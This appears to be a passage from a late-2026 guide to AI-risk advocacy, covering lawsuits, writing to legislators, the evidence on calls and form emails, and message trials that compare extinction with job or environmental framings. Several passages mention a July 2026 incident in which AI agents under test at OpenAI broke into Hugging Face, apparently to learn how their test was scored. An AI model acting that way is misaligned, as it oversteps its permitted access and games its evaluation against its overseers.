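**Law.** In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing and releasing new models (Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case on the theory that catastrophic risk is a public nuisance. Losing such a case on appeal could hurt later ones, because the ruling would bind California's lower courts. Lawyers who don't bring lawsuits can still write contracts that require AI suppliers to report incidents, or advise employees who want to disclose a danger.

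**Teaching.** The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Signing requires little of a union. A member can ask their branch to propose something more specific, such as support for a named bill. In class, a teacher can have pupils compare two claims about AI and find out what was counted to support each one. If pupils start repeating the teacher's opinion without the reasons for it, the lesson has become campaigning, which many schools forbid.

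**Journalism.** The Tarbell Fellowship trains writers in AI reporting and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. Local reporters can also cover AI without a fellowship, for example by asking a hospital or water company which decisions its AI agents can make without a person's approval. Journalists may have to give up other kinds of action, because many newsrooms ban staff from marching or donating to political causes, and a reporter known as a campaigner will have a harder time persuading sceptical readers.

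**Insurance.** An underwriter who covers a business that uses AI agents can ask what the agents have access to, who reviews their work and how quickly someone can shut them down, and can charge more for bad answers. If better controls cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 2% a year to 1%, they reduce expected claims by $100,000 a year, so the insurer can offer a real discount. This works for accidents small enough for an insurer to cover, but no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that killed very many people, so premiums give companies almost no reason to prevent one. Underwriters should also watch for clients who give the same reassuring answers every year and have never tested the shutdown.

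## Contacting elected representatives and voting

A legislature can order AI companies to guard against a catastrophe, which insurance premiums won't make them do. Few people ask their legislators for anything. About 22% of American adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year, but the true share is probably about one in seven because people overstate their civic activity.

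### Choosing a request and finding the right office

A useful message asks for one thing that the recipient can do. For example, a constituent can ask a legislator to cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which aims to ensure that companies can rein in their own systems in an emergency. A request to "take AI seriously" is too vague to act on. The September phone script from 5 Calls lists six possible requests, including that bill and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Callers can choose one to three of them, but one request per message works better because staff sort messages by subject, and several requests make that harder.

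Any bill that hasn't become law, such as H.R. 9917, lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. After that, constituents can ask their representative to back a new version when someone introduces one. They can also ask their representative to support a select committee on AI. Before the midterms, Democrats discussed creating one if they won the House, which they did, so January is a good time to ask.

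Writing only to people who represent you makes sense. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* reports that many state legislative offices discarded messages from people outside the district. State legislators are worth including because they also pass AI laws and have far fewer constituents. A New Hampshire state representative has about 3,000, compared with about 760,000 for an average member of the US House.

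It also helps to know where the legislator stands, which usually takes a few minutes to find from their votes, cosponsored bills and public statements. Messages are most likely to influence legislators who are undecided. Constituents can ask those who already agree to do something harder, such as speaking in a debate or requesting a hearing.

### What staff do with a message

Most congressional offices handle mail in roughly the same way:

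1. A junior staff member or intern checks that the sender lives in the district.
2. They log the message in a database with others on the same subject.
3. They send the office's standard reply on that subject, or draft a new one for a senior colleague to approve.
4. Someone summarises the mail in a report, usually once a week.

Only about half of offices send their reports on constituent mail to the legislator, though 78% send them to the chief of staff. About half list just the issues that drew the most mail, and a quarter quote constituents' own words. A message can therefore get noticed by arriving with many others or by being memorable. The average House office received about 65,000 emails in 2020, or 1,250 a week. Thirty emails sent in the same week would make up about 2.4% of that week's total, but spread over six months they would amount to about one a week.

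Here is a message that would suit this process:

> I live in Dayton and run a hospital pharmacy. Our supplier now lets AI agents manage orders, and nobody can tell me who would shut them down if they went wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Will the Representative please cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act when it returns in the new Congress? I would like to know the Representative's position. My full address is below.

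A good message to a representative contains a local detail, a reason, one request and a question that a standard reply may not answer. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 91% of congressional staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect the district, but only 9% often received this information. Similarly, 79% said personal stories would help, but only 18% often received them.

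A phone call takes a minute or two. The person who answers is usually a junior staff member who is there to record your view, so you don't need to prepare for a debate. 5 Calls advises people who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that staff can count the call.

A visit takes more planning. Visitors should request a meeting at the Washington or local office two to four weeks ahead, and say who is coming and what they want to discuss. They can expect 15 to 30 minutes, probably with a staff member, and should leave behind a one- or two-page summary of their request.

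Access to senior policymakers is unequal. In an experiment described in Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as local campaign donors rather than local constituents. In another experiment, state legislators answered 60.5% of emails from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3% of identical emails from "DeShawn Jackson". If a constituent gets no reply, that doesn't necessarily mean the message was at fault.

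Constituents who get no answer after two or three weeks can write again and mention the first message. If the reply doesn't address the request, they can politely say so and ask again. After a vote, they can thank the office or express disappointment. Groups can also get to know the legislative assistant who covers technology, as 79% of staff recommended in the Foundation's research. Persistence sometimes gets results quickly where few people are asking. One Australian reported that about 15 emails and two meetings, which took about four hours, might lead to a discussion of an AI safety institute in Parliament.

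### Experiments on legislators' votes

Researchers have run two randomised experiments on whether messages from constituents change how legislators vote. Both covered state legislatures and a single bill.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment on 120 New Hampshire legislators with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Software directed the coalition's supporters to email a randomly chosen group of the legislators but not the others. Bergan then tracked two key votes, on whether to shelve the bill and whether to pass it. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, an average of three emails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Assuming 60 legislators in each group, the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way, so the real effect could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 40 points.

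The second experiment took place during a 2011 Michigan campaign for a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. At 22 calls per legislator, that is one extra vote for about every 180 calls.

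Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough to influence them. But the experiment was too small to be sure that the extra calls made no difference. Even if the 148 legislators were split evenly into four groups of 37, two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to rule out chance.

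Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller for publicised and polarising issues. Bullying got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on the bill. AI now gets a lot of coverage, Democrats worry about it more than Republicans do, and some of the richest companies in the world lobby on it. The Michigan result is therefore a better guide to an obscure state bill on AI in hospitals than to a federal ban on superintelligence.

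Other evidence is mixed. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, analysed what happened to legislation there and found that constituent contacts seemed to matter a lot, while campaign contributions had no significant effect. The study was observational, so popular bills may simply have attracted more contacts. By contrast, a survey of state legislators in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that more messages made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the senders on obscure ones. The proposed reason is that email has made messages so easy to send that their number no longer shows how much people care, and legislators instead go by whether they trust the source.

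The evidence for professional lobbying is no better. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no sign that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Most lobbyists would reply that their influence comes from relationships built over years, which a short experiment can't test.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two voting experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. Its model assumes smaller effects than the experiments found, and uses past Congressional votes to estimate how often a small shift would have flipped the result. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. A campaign of 19,000 messages to Congress would have about a 1% chance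 of changing the result.

At ten minutes each, 2.2 million messages would take 367,000 hours. The review estimates the cost at $58 million, including volunteers' time, and concludes that this would probably be a better use of money than more alignment research if it won a strong federal safety law. One message would have roughly a 1 in 2 million chance of changing the outcome. That estimate is extrapolated from votes on smoking and bullying, and its similarity to the chance in the earlier invented threshold example is a coincidence.

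### Personal, form and AI-written messages

The two experiments show little about whether to write your own message or sign one that a campaign group has prepared. The Congressional Management Foundation has asked congressional staff about this directly. In late 2010, for *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), it asked them how much each kind of contact would influence a legislator who had not yet made a firm decision. It repeated the question in 2015.

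| Contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by constituents | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Personal email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

Congressional staff rank a personal email far above a form one. They have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter, and the Congressional Management Foundation trains people to lobby Congress, but flattery wouldn't explain that gap. In 2010, over half of staff believed that most identical messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval. Form emails make up 70% to 90% of the messages each member of Congress receives, according to the Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress*. Form emails seldom change a legislator's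 mind, but staff use their volume to decide which issues need attention.

Whether a personal email is worth the extra time depends on which column you rely on. Suppose a form email takes two minutes and a personal one takes 20. By the share of staff who expect "a lot" of influence, the personal email is 19 times as good and easily worth the time. By the share who expect at least some, it is less than twice as good, and ten people sending form emails would do more in the same total time. *Writing Your Representatives* says the New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form letters, and they seem to have worked. Three form emails may be a lot for a state office that receives very little mail, but Congress gets so many that one more probably only adds to a tally.

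AI tools offer a way around the choice, since they can produce a personal-looking message in seconds. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* page drafts an email on the issues a user selects, lets them edit it and sends it. The best evidence on whether such tools help comes from petitions. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, which added an AI writing tool in 2023. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia, so the researchers could compare how petitions changed in each place.

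The tool made the typical petition about 55 words longer, raised its reading level by one and a half school grades and made petitions about 9% more alike. Raters found petitions from the period when AI was available better written and more persuasive. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points, and the share that got a comment within a month didn't change significantly. Perhaps readers noticed the sameness, or good writing no longer showed that the organiser cared. These results are for petition signers, and legislators' staff have more practice at spotting identical text.

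Some British MPs' offices are already frustrated with AI-written and mass-campaign emails. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* quotes a caseworker for a Labour MP who says that half the office's emails involve AI in some form. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that another Labour MP's staff have stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns to concentrate on individual letters. People can still use AI for help with spelling or structure, but they should write the local detail and their reason for writing themselves, and cut anything the tool adds.

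### How many emails it took to win a signature

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to win over legislators on extinction risk. It asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that cites warnings of extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza (2026).

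The evaluation's two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI commented on the draft, and many of the figures came from its report and staff. The evaluation discloses these ties at the top. It concludes that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, a judgement that deserves less trust than the counts.

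British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails. The evaluation attributes to these emails about 5 to 10 signatories, or between 4% and 8% of the total. That works out at 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signatory, or about 170 to 330 hours of volunteers' time at ten minutes an email. ControlAI's tools can be much quicker, and at two minutes an email the time falls to between 33 and 67 hours per signatory.

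Direct briefings won nearly all the other signatories. About three full-time staff arranged more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Three people working 160 hours a month for 16 months put in about 7,700 hours, or about 65 for each of the remaining signatories. On these figures, a briefing campaign takes far less time per signatory than ten-minute emails and about as much as two-minute ones. But volunteers can't easily do this work, and staff need salaries.

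The evaluation doesn't explain how ControlAI arrived at its estimate of 5 to 10. The estimate could be too high if some of those politicians would have signed anyway, or too low if emails persuaded others to accept a meeting and ControlAI credited their signatures to its staff. The American results are even less clear. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in both countries sent over 160,000 messages through its tools. British subscribers sent only a small part of these, so most went to American legislators, and neither source estimates how many of those legislators changed position.

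Politicians' signatures do not guarantee legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared. Signatories also leave office. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of MPs, shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election.

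Mass letter-writing has sometimes preceded a new law. In the Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a binding climate law. The campaign got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. By contrast, ControlAI started with about three people working on Parliament and an idea that few MPs had heard of.

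### Did calls defeat the 2025 moratorium?

American campaigners often cite the defeat of a moratorium on state AI laws as proof that calling elected representatives works. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. PauseAI US and others urged people to object, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That margin is poor evidence of what callers achieved, because the provision was already lost by the final vote. Even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Whatever changed senators' minds had happened before then.

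At that stage, forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors wrote another. Senators had reason to listen, since the moratorium would have overridden their states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had a particular interest because her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She agreed a weaker five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it within about a day as child-safety groups and others objected. Her reversal is the best evidence that pressure mattered, but the pressure came from organisations, officials and conservative commentators as well as constituents' phone calls.

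Some of the calls were probably wasted. One widely shared appeal asked people to phone senators on the Budget Committee even if they lived in other states. Its sample script relied on the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget items out of budget bills. A commenter pointed out that even the provision's supporters knew about that rule, and recommended arguing about the harm the provision would do instead.

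Testing the claim properly would require the offices' call records and the dates when senators changed position. If undecided senators who got more calls from home moved sooner than similar senators who got fewer, that would be good evidence for it. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that calls may have made it easier for some Republicans to oppose their leaders, and that the moratorium could well have failed anyway. The dispute continued after the vote. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the defence bill later that year, and in December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

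### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections in which AI was a prominent issue. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI didn't appear to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the pre-election polls, in which AI ranked far behind the economy.

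AI companies and their critics also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safety rules. Transformer concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

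The election results don't show that money failed or that safety won votes. Groups often support candidates who would win anyway, and Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so any group that had backed more Democrats would look successful whatever it spent. A fairer test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, with and without a group's money. Even if the money had little to do with the result, a politician who has just watched a well-funded group lose may worry less about opposing it.

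According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has also become much more likely. The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents from companies on their own, but a law needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Some Republican votes are therefore essential, so a constituent with a Republican senator may be better placed to help than one whose senators already support such legislation.

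### Using a vote between now and 2028

The next elections for Congress and the presidency are in November 2028, 23 months away. Someone who expects a point of no return within 18 months will mostly have to persuade the people who already hold office. Some voters will have earlier chances to vote, because Virginia and New Jersey elect their legislatures in November 2027, and parties begin choosing their candidates for Congress in primaries in the spring of 2028.

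Primaries deserve more attention than they get. In a safe seat, the primary effectively picks the winner, and each vote is likelier to matter because far fewer people vote than in the general election. Some states let only registered party members vote in a primary, and the deadline for joining the party can be weeks or months earlier, so it helps to check both rules early.

Candidates are also easier to question than incumbents, because they need support and have few staff to shield them. At a public event, a voter can ask about one decision the candidate would face, such as whether they would vote to require outside testing before a company trains a more powerful model. A candidate who says only that AI brings opportunities and risks hasn't answered. A voter who writes down the reply can quote it if the candidate wins.

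A ballot doesn't show why someone voted as they did, so a voter can send the winner a short email afterwards saying whether their answer on AI won or lost that vote. This takes five minutes, and is most likely to influence a new legislator who has not yet settled on a position.

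## Talking about AI risk and choosing what to say

Talking about AI risk can lead someone else to email a new legislator too, while a single email reaches only one office. MIRI and Wiblin both put conversation first in their advice to the public. Deciding what to say is harder, and in the message trials so far, opening with extinction has usually been least effective.

### Why the guides start with conversation

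Most people can't check the arguments about superintelligence themselves, so they go by what people they trust seem to think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to election studies from the 1940s, which found that voters' decisions depended mainly on talking to respected people in their own communities. Researchers have since found the same in other countries.

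A stranger's credentials seem not to matter much. In an American experiment with 2,142 people, Brodeur tested messages about AI's environmental impact and found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment didn't test messages from friends or relatives, so it doesn't show how much personal trust adds.

Many people may also hide a worry about AI that they think is unusual. Each person takes the others' silence as a sign that nobody else is worried, and so keeps quiet too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) describes the same pattern with climate change, where people underestimate how many others are concerned and therefore say less about it themselves.

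This probably holds for some worries about AI and not for others. The Associated Press found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. If your friends were a random sample of American adults, the chance that none of five agreed would be less than 1%. Friends tend to resemble one another, so the real chance is higher, but someone with this worry is very unlikely to be alone. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, cite several surveys in which most people thought a catastrophe unlikely, so someone who brings up extinction at dinner may be right to think that nobody else at the table expects it.

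Finding out that others agree can also lead people to act. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) describes research linking activism to outrage and moral conviction, especially among people who believe that others share their values.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends beginning with something nearly everyone wants, such as technology that works as intended, and avoiding terms like "alignment". It also suggests mentioning real incidents, explaining how you came to worry, admitting what you don't know, and offering something the other person can do. It advises listening first. For example, if a friend complains that their employer uses AI to sort job applications, you could ask what bothers them. If they say that no person seems responsible for the decisions, you can relate that concern to the problem of systems that nobody controls.

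The Center for AI Safety thinks that worries about unemployment can lead into the subject in the same way, because they are often worries about losing control of one's life. A reader of Transformer objected that losing control of AI is not an extension of losing jobs to it. The reader has a point, since a company could automate every job in the country with systems that obeyed it perfectly. Anyone who starts with jobs has to explain the connection, because listeners may not make it themselves.

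### What the message trials found

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, including extinction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

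Of the six message themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

A test like this compares messages with each other, so some have to come last even if all of them are persuasive. People found the extinction messages less compelling than the others, but the extinction messages may still have had an effect. The test also doesn't show that anybody would have acted on the messages about jobs.

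In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults to measure their willingness to act. The lab preregistered the trial, meaning that it fixed its plan before collecting the data. Members of the lab write in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the scores on the lab's index as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

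The strongest argument scores exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the others against it. The scores are not percentages of people. If zero means no effect, the extinction argument moved people about a seventh as far as the environmental one. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 20 percentage points, the extinction argument would have raised it by about 3. But if the environmental argument raised it by only 3 points, the extinction argument would have raised it by about 0.4, and the two would be hard to tell apart. The index is therefore better evidence of how the arguments rank than of how much they differ.

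More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial more informative than an ordinary opinion poll. But that figure combines the readers of all 11 arguments. If the lab divided people evenly, each group had about 315 members, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

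The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This doesn't mean making people angry will make them act, since people ready to act may be angrier to begin with. A randomised trial of 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans found that positive messages did the most to encourage collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

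Environmental harm may have scored so well because people can see how to fight it. A data centre needs planning permission and often a water permit, so opponents know which officials to persuade and by when, whereas no equivalent official can refuse permission for superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction does badly:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and become defensive when they get one.
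- They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.
- They engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. The paper responds that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should have made loss of control easier to imagine, but the American and British trials both took place before the break-in.

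The later *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, found that one story appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It begins with harms people already know, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then describes the Hugging Face break-in, moves on to catastrophes that people or AI itself could cause, including extinction, and ends with specific rules, such as government testing and a "kill switch". Engagious studied people's reactions to the story, which may differ from what they would do about it.

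A specific story can also make catastrophe more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an older experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The story was hypothetical and set in the future, yet it did better than real ones from news reports. It is easier to write a vivid story about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control, because misuse has a familiar kind of villain.

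### What people worry about

Surveys of concern about AI are less consistent than the trials. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

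Figures on public concern about loss of control conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of people are concerned and that this share has held steady. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two claims probably come from different survey questions, and campaigners shouldn't quote either as a trend.

*Persuasion with precision*, by the public relations consultancy Teneo, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried the British public and politicians more than jobs did. That need not contradict the trials, because people can worry a lot about something without seeing anything to do about it. In Social Change Lab's trial, for example, job losses were the harm people mentioned most without prompting, but only a middling reason to act.

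Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. But someone who plans to open with jobs needs to know whether a listener who starts out worried about jobs ever comes to care about extinction. Finding out would mean following the same people for months, which a single survey can't do.

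### Whether willing people act

Campaigners ultimately want signatures, emails and people at meetings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Signing meant going to another website, entering a name and email address and submitting the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

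The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a mixture of all strategies added 23.7.

In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the conversation and found almost no correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). With only 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result is a good reason to distrust tests that measure only opinions, but it doesn't show that opinion and action are unrelated. Social Change Lab asked about willingness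 to act, which is closer to action than support is and may predict it better.

The chatbot increased support mainly among people who had not supported the cause before, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. So a friend who doubts that AI is dangerous may need facts, while one who already worries about it probably needs a request, such as "Could you email her office tonight? I'll send you the link."

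At the rates above, ten seven-minute conversations would produce between one and two extra signatures, or roughly one for every 35 to 55 minutes of talking. Each signature could take longer in practice, because the participants were paid to listen and the chatbot was skilled at persuasion. It could also take less time, because friends trust each other more than they trust a chatbot and may pass the message on.

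Campaigners can also be wrong about which wording works. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate protest movement, helped test Facebook adverts for its local talks on more than 350,000 users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Earlier interviews had suggested that people would respond better to a polite request. Shreedhar (2026) reports in *Tell, don't ask* that they responded better when urged not to stand by idly, especially when the advert had a picture of flooding. Protest photographs, which the movement normally used, did less well.

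The trial counted clicks to register interest, and Shreedhar warns that clicking an advert is very different from turning up. Birmingham responded most and Cardiff least, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. AI risk has no image as familiar as a flooded street, so the same wording could sound overdramatic.

A local group can compare two invitations by sending each to a different 100 people, chosen at random from its mailing list, and counting how many from each set attend. If about 10% attend, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could easily be chance, but the group will still learn whether one invitation is much better.

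### The case for naming extinction first

Honesty is the main reason to mention extinction early. If you are mainly worried about extinction but talk only about jobs, a friend will misunderstand why you are asking for their help. They may also trust you less once they find out.

Opponents have also noticed the message trials. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who wants faster AI development, attacks organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He also argues that the public already overestimates the environmental harm of data centres. If campaigners chose the environmental argument because it scored 100, his complaint would be fair.

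Starting with a present harm is honest if the harm is real and the speaker cares about it. One check is whether they would still mention it if it had done badly in the trials. Parents who already worry about what a chatbot tells their children can say so, but someone who has never thought about AI's water use shouldn't start with it.

The other argument is that someone who joins a campaign because of a particular harm will want laws that deal with that harm, and those laws may do little about extinction.

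| Opening | What a listener may want | Likely effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, taxes on automation | Small |
| Children | Age limits, safer chatbots | Small, unless the law also requires outside testing of the most powerful models |
| Data centres | No building nearby | Some delay, if companies cannot build elsewhere |
| Extinction | Limits on training, a treaty | Large, if the limits hold worldwide |

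Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticises a bill for an American moratorium for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for offering no route to an international treaty that would stop development from moving abroad. It calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more supporters and stronger lobbies.

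Opening with extinction has also worked with some audiences, such as the British parliamentarians ControlAI briefed. A politician in a half-hour meeting can ask questions, while someone scrolling past an advert sees one sentence. An hour's conversation with a close friend is more like the briefing, so the survey results are a weaker reason to avoid mentioning extinction to friends than to strangers.

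Speakers who mention extinction should avoid making it sound inevitable. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to explain social issues, has researched American attitudes to AI since 2022, including through 100 brief interviews described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its team argues in The Contrarian that both utopian and apocalyptic talk leave people feeling that nothing can be done. The institute recommends explaining that people make AI products and that lawmakers can regulate AI companies, as they do companies in other industries.

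It also advises against describing AI as if it had human emotions and motives. This advice is harder to follow when describing the July break-in, because the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had approved. A speaker can still make the company the subject of the sentence by saying that OpenAI was testing AI agents and failed to contain them.

### Can people who know little do harm?

The forum commenters who warned against amateur outreach in 2017 worried about the field's reputation. Researchers who came across a bad argument might dismiss the good ones too. First impressions can also be hard to correct, so someone who first hears about AI risk as the plot of a *Terminator* film may pay less attention to a careful explanation later.

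The objection was stronger then, because few people outside the field had heard of the problem and AI researchers were the audience that mattered most. Now the heads of the largest AI companies have called for slower development, and most voters have a view on the subject. The issue is constantly in the news, so a clumsy remark at dinner can do very little harm to its reputation.

A clumsy video about AI risk can do more harm than a clumsy conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips got advice on telling their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity. The Frame Fellowship, which hosted it, was recruiting people who know how to hold an audience but may know little about AI. Recruiting them could be worthwhile if someone who understands the subject checks each script,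 since one check benefits every viewer.

*Effective AI Outreach* disagrees with the 2017 commenters. It argues that public concern drives government action, so keeping quiet until everyone is an expert would lose the pressure needed to pass safety laws. Its historical examples show that public pressure can work, but they don't show how much harm careless speakers do, which nobody seems to have measured for AI. *Messages, frames and messengers* suggests a compromise, which is to set up an organisation modelled on Climate Outreach, a British body that turns audience research into free guidance and trains trusted people to use it. The post presents some of its claims as guesses for others to check.

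Until such training exists, a beginner can prepare in an evening or two by learning a few things well:

1. One incident, in accurate detail. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI scored their test. It is true that OpenAI lost control of them, and false that they were trying to take over the world.
2. How much experts disagree. "Experts say AI will kill us" misrepresents the survey by Grace and colleagues, while "many researchers think there is at least a one in ten chance of something as bad as extinction" is fair.
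3. Why a company can't simply correct a dangerous model's code, as it could with an ordinary program.
4. What your request would do, and the best argument against it. For most American proposals this is China, and the honest answer is that a national law would buy time or set an example but couldn't bind another country.

It helps to practise explaining the argument to a friend and then ask them to explain it back. If they say that robots will soon become conscious and hate us, your explanation needs to change. If you can't answer a question, it's better to say so and offer to look it up.

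### One message with two openings

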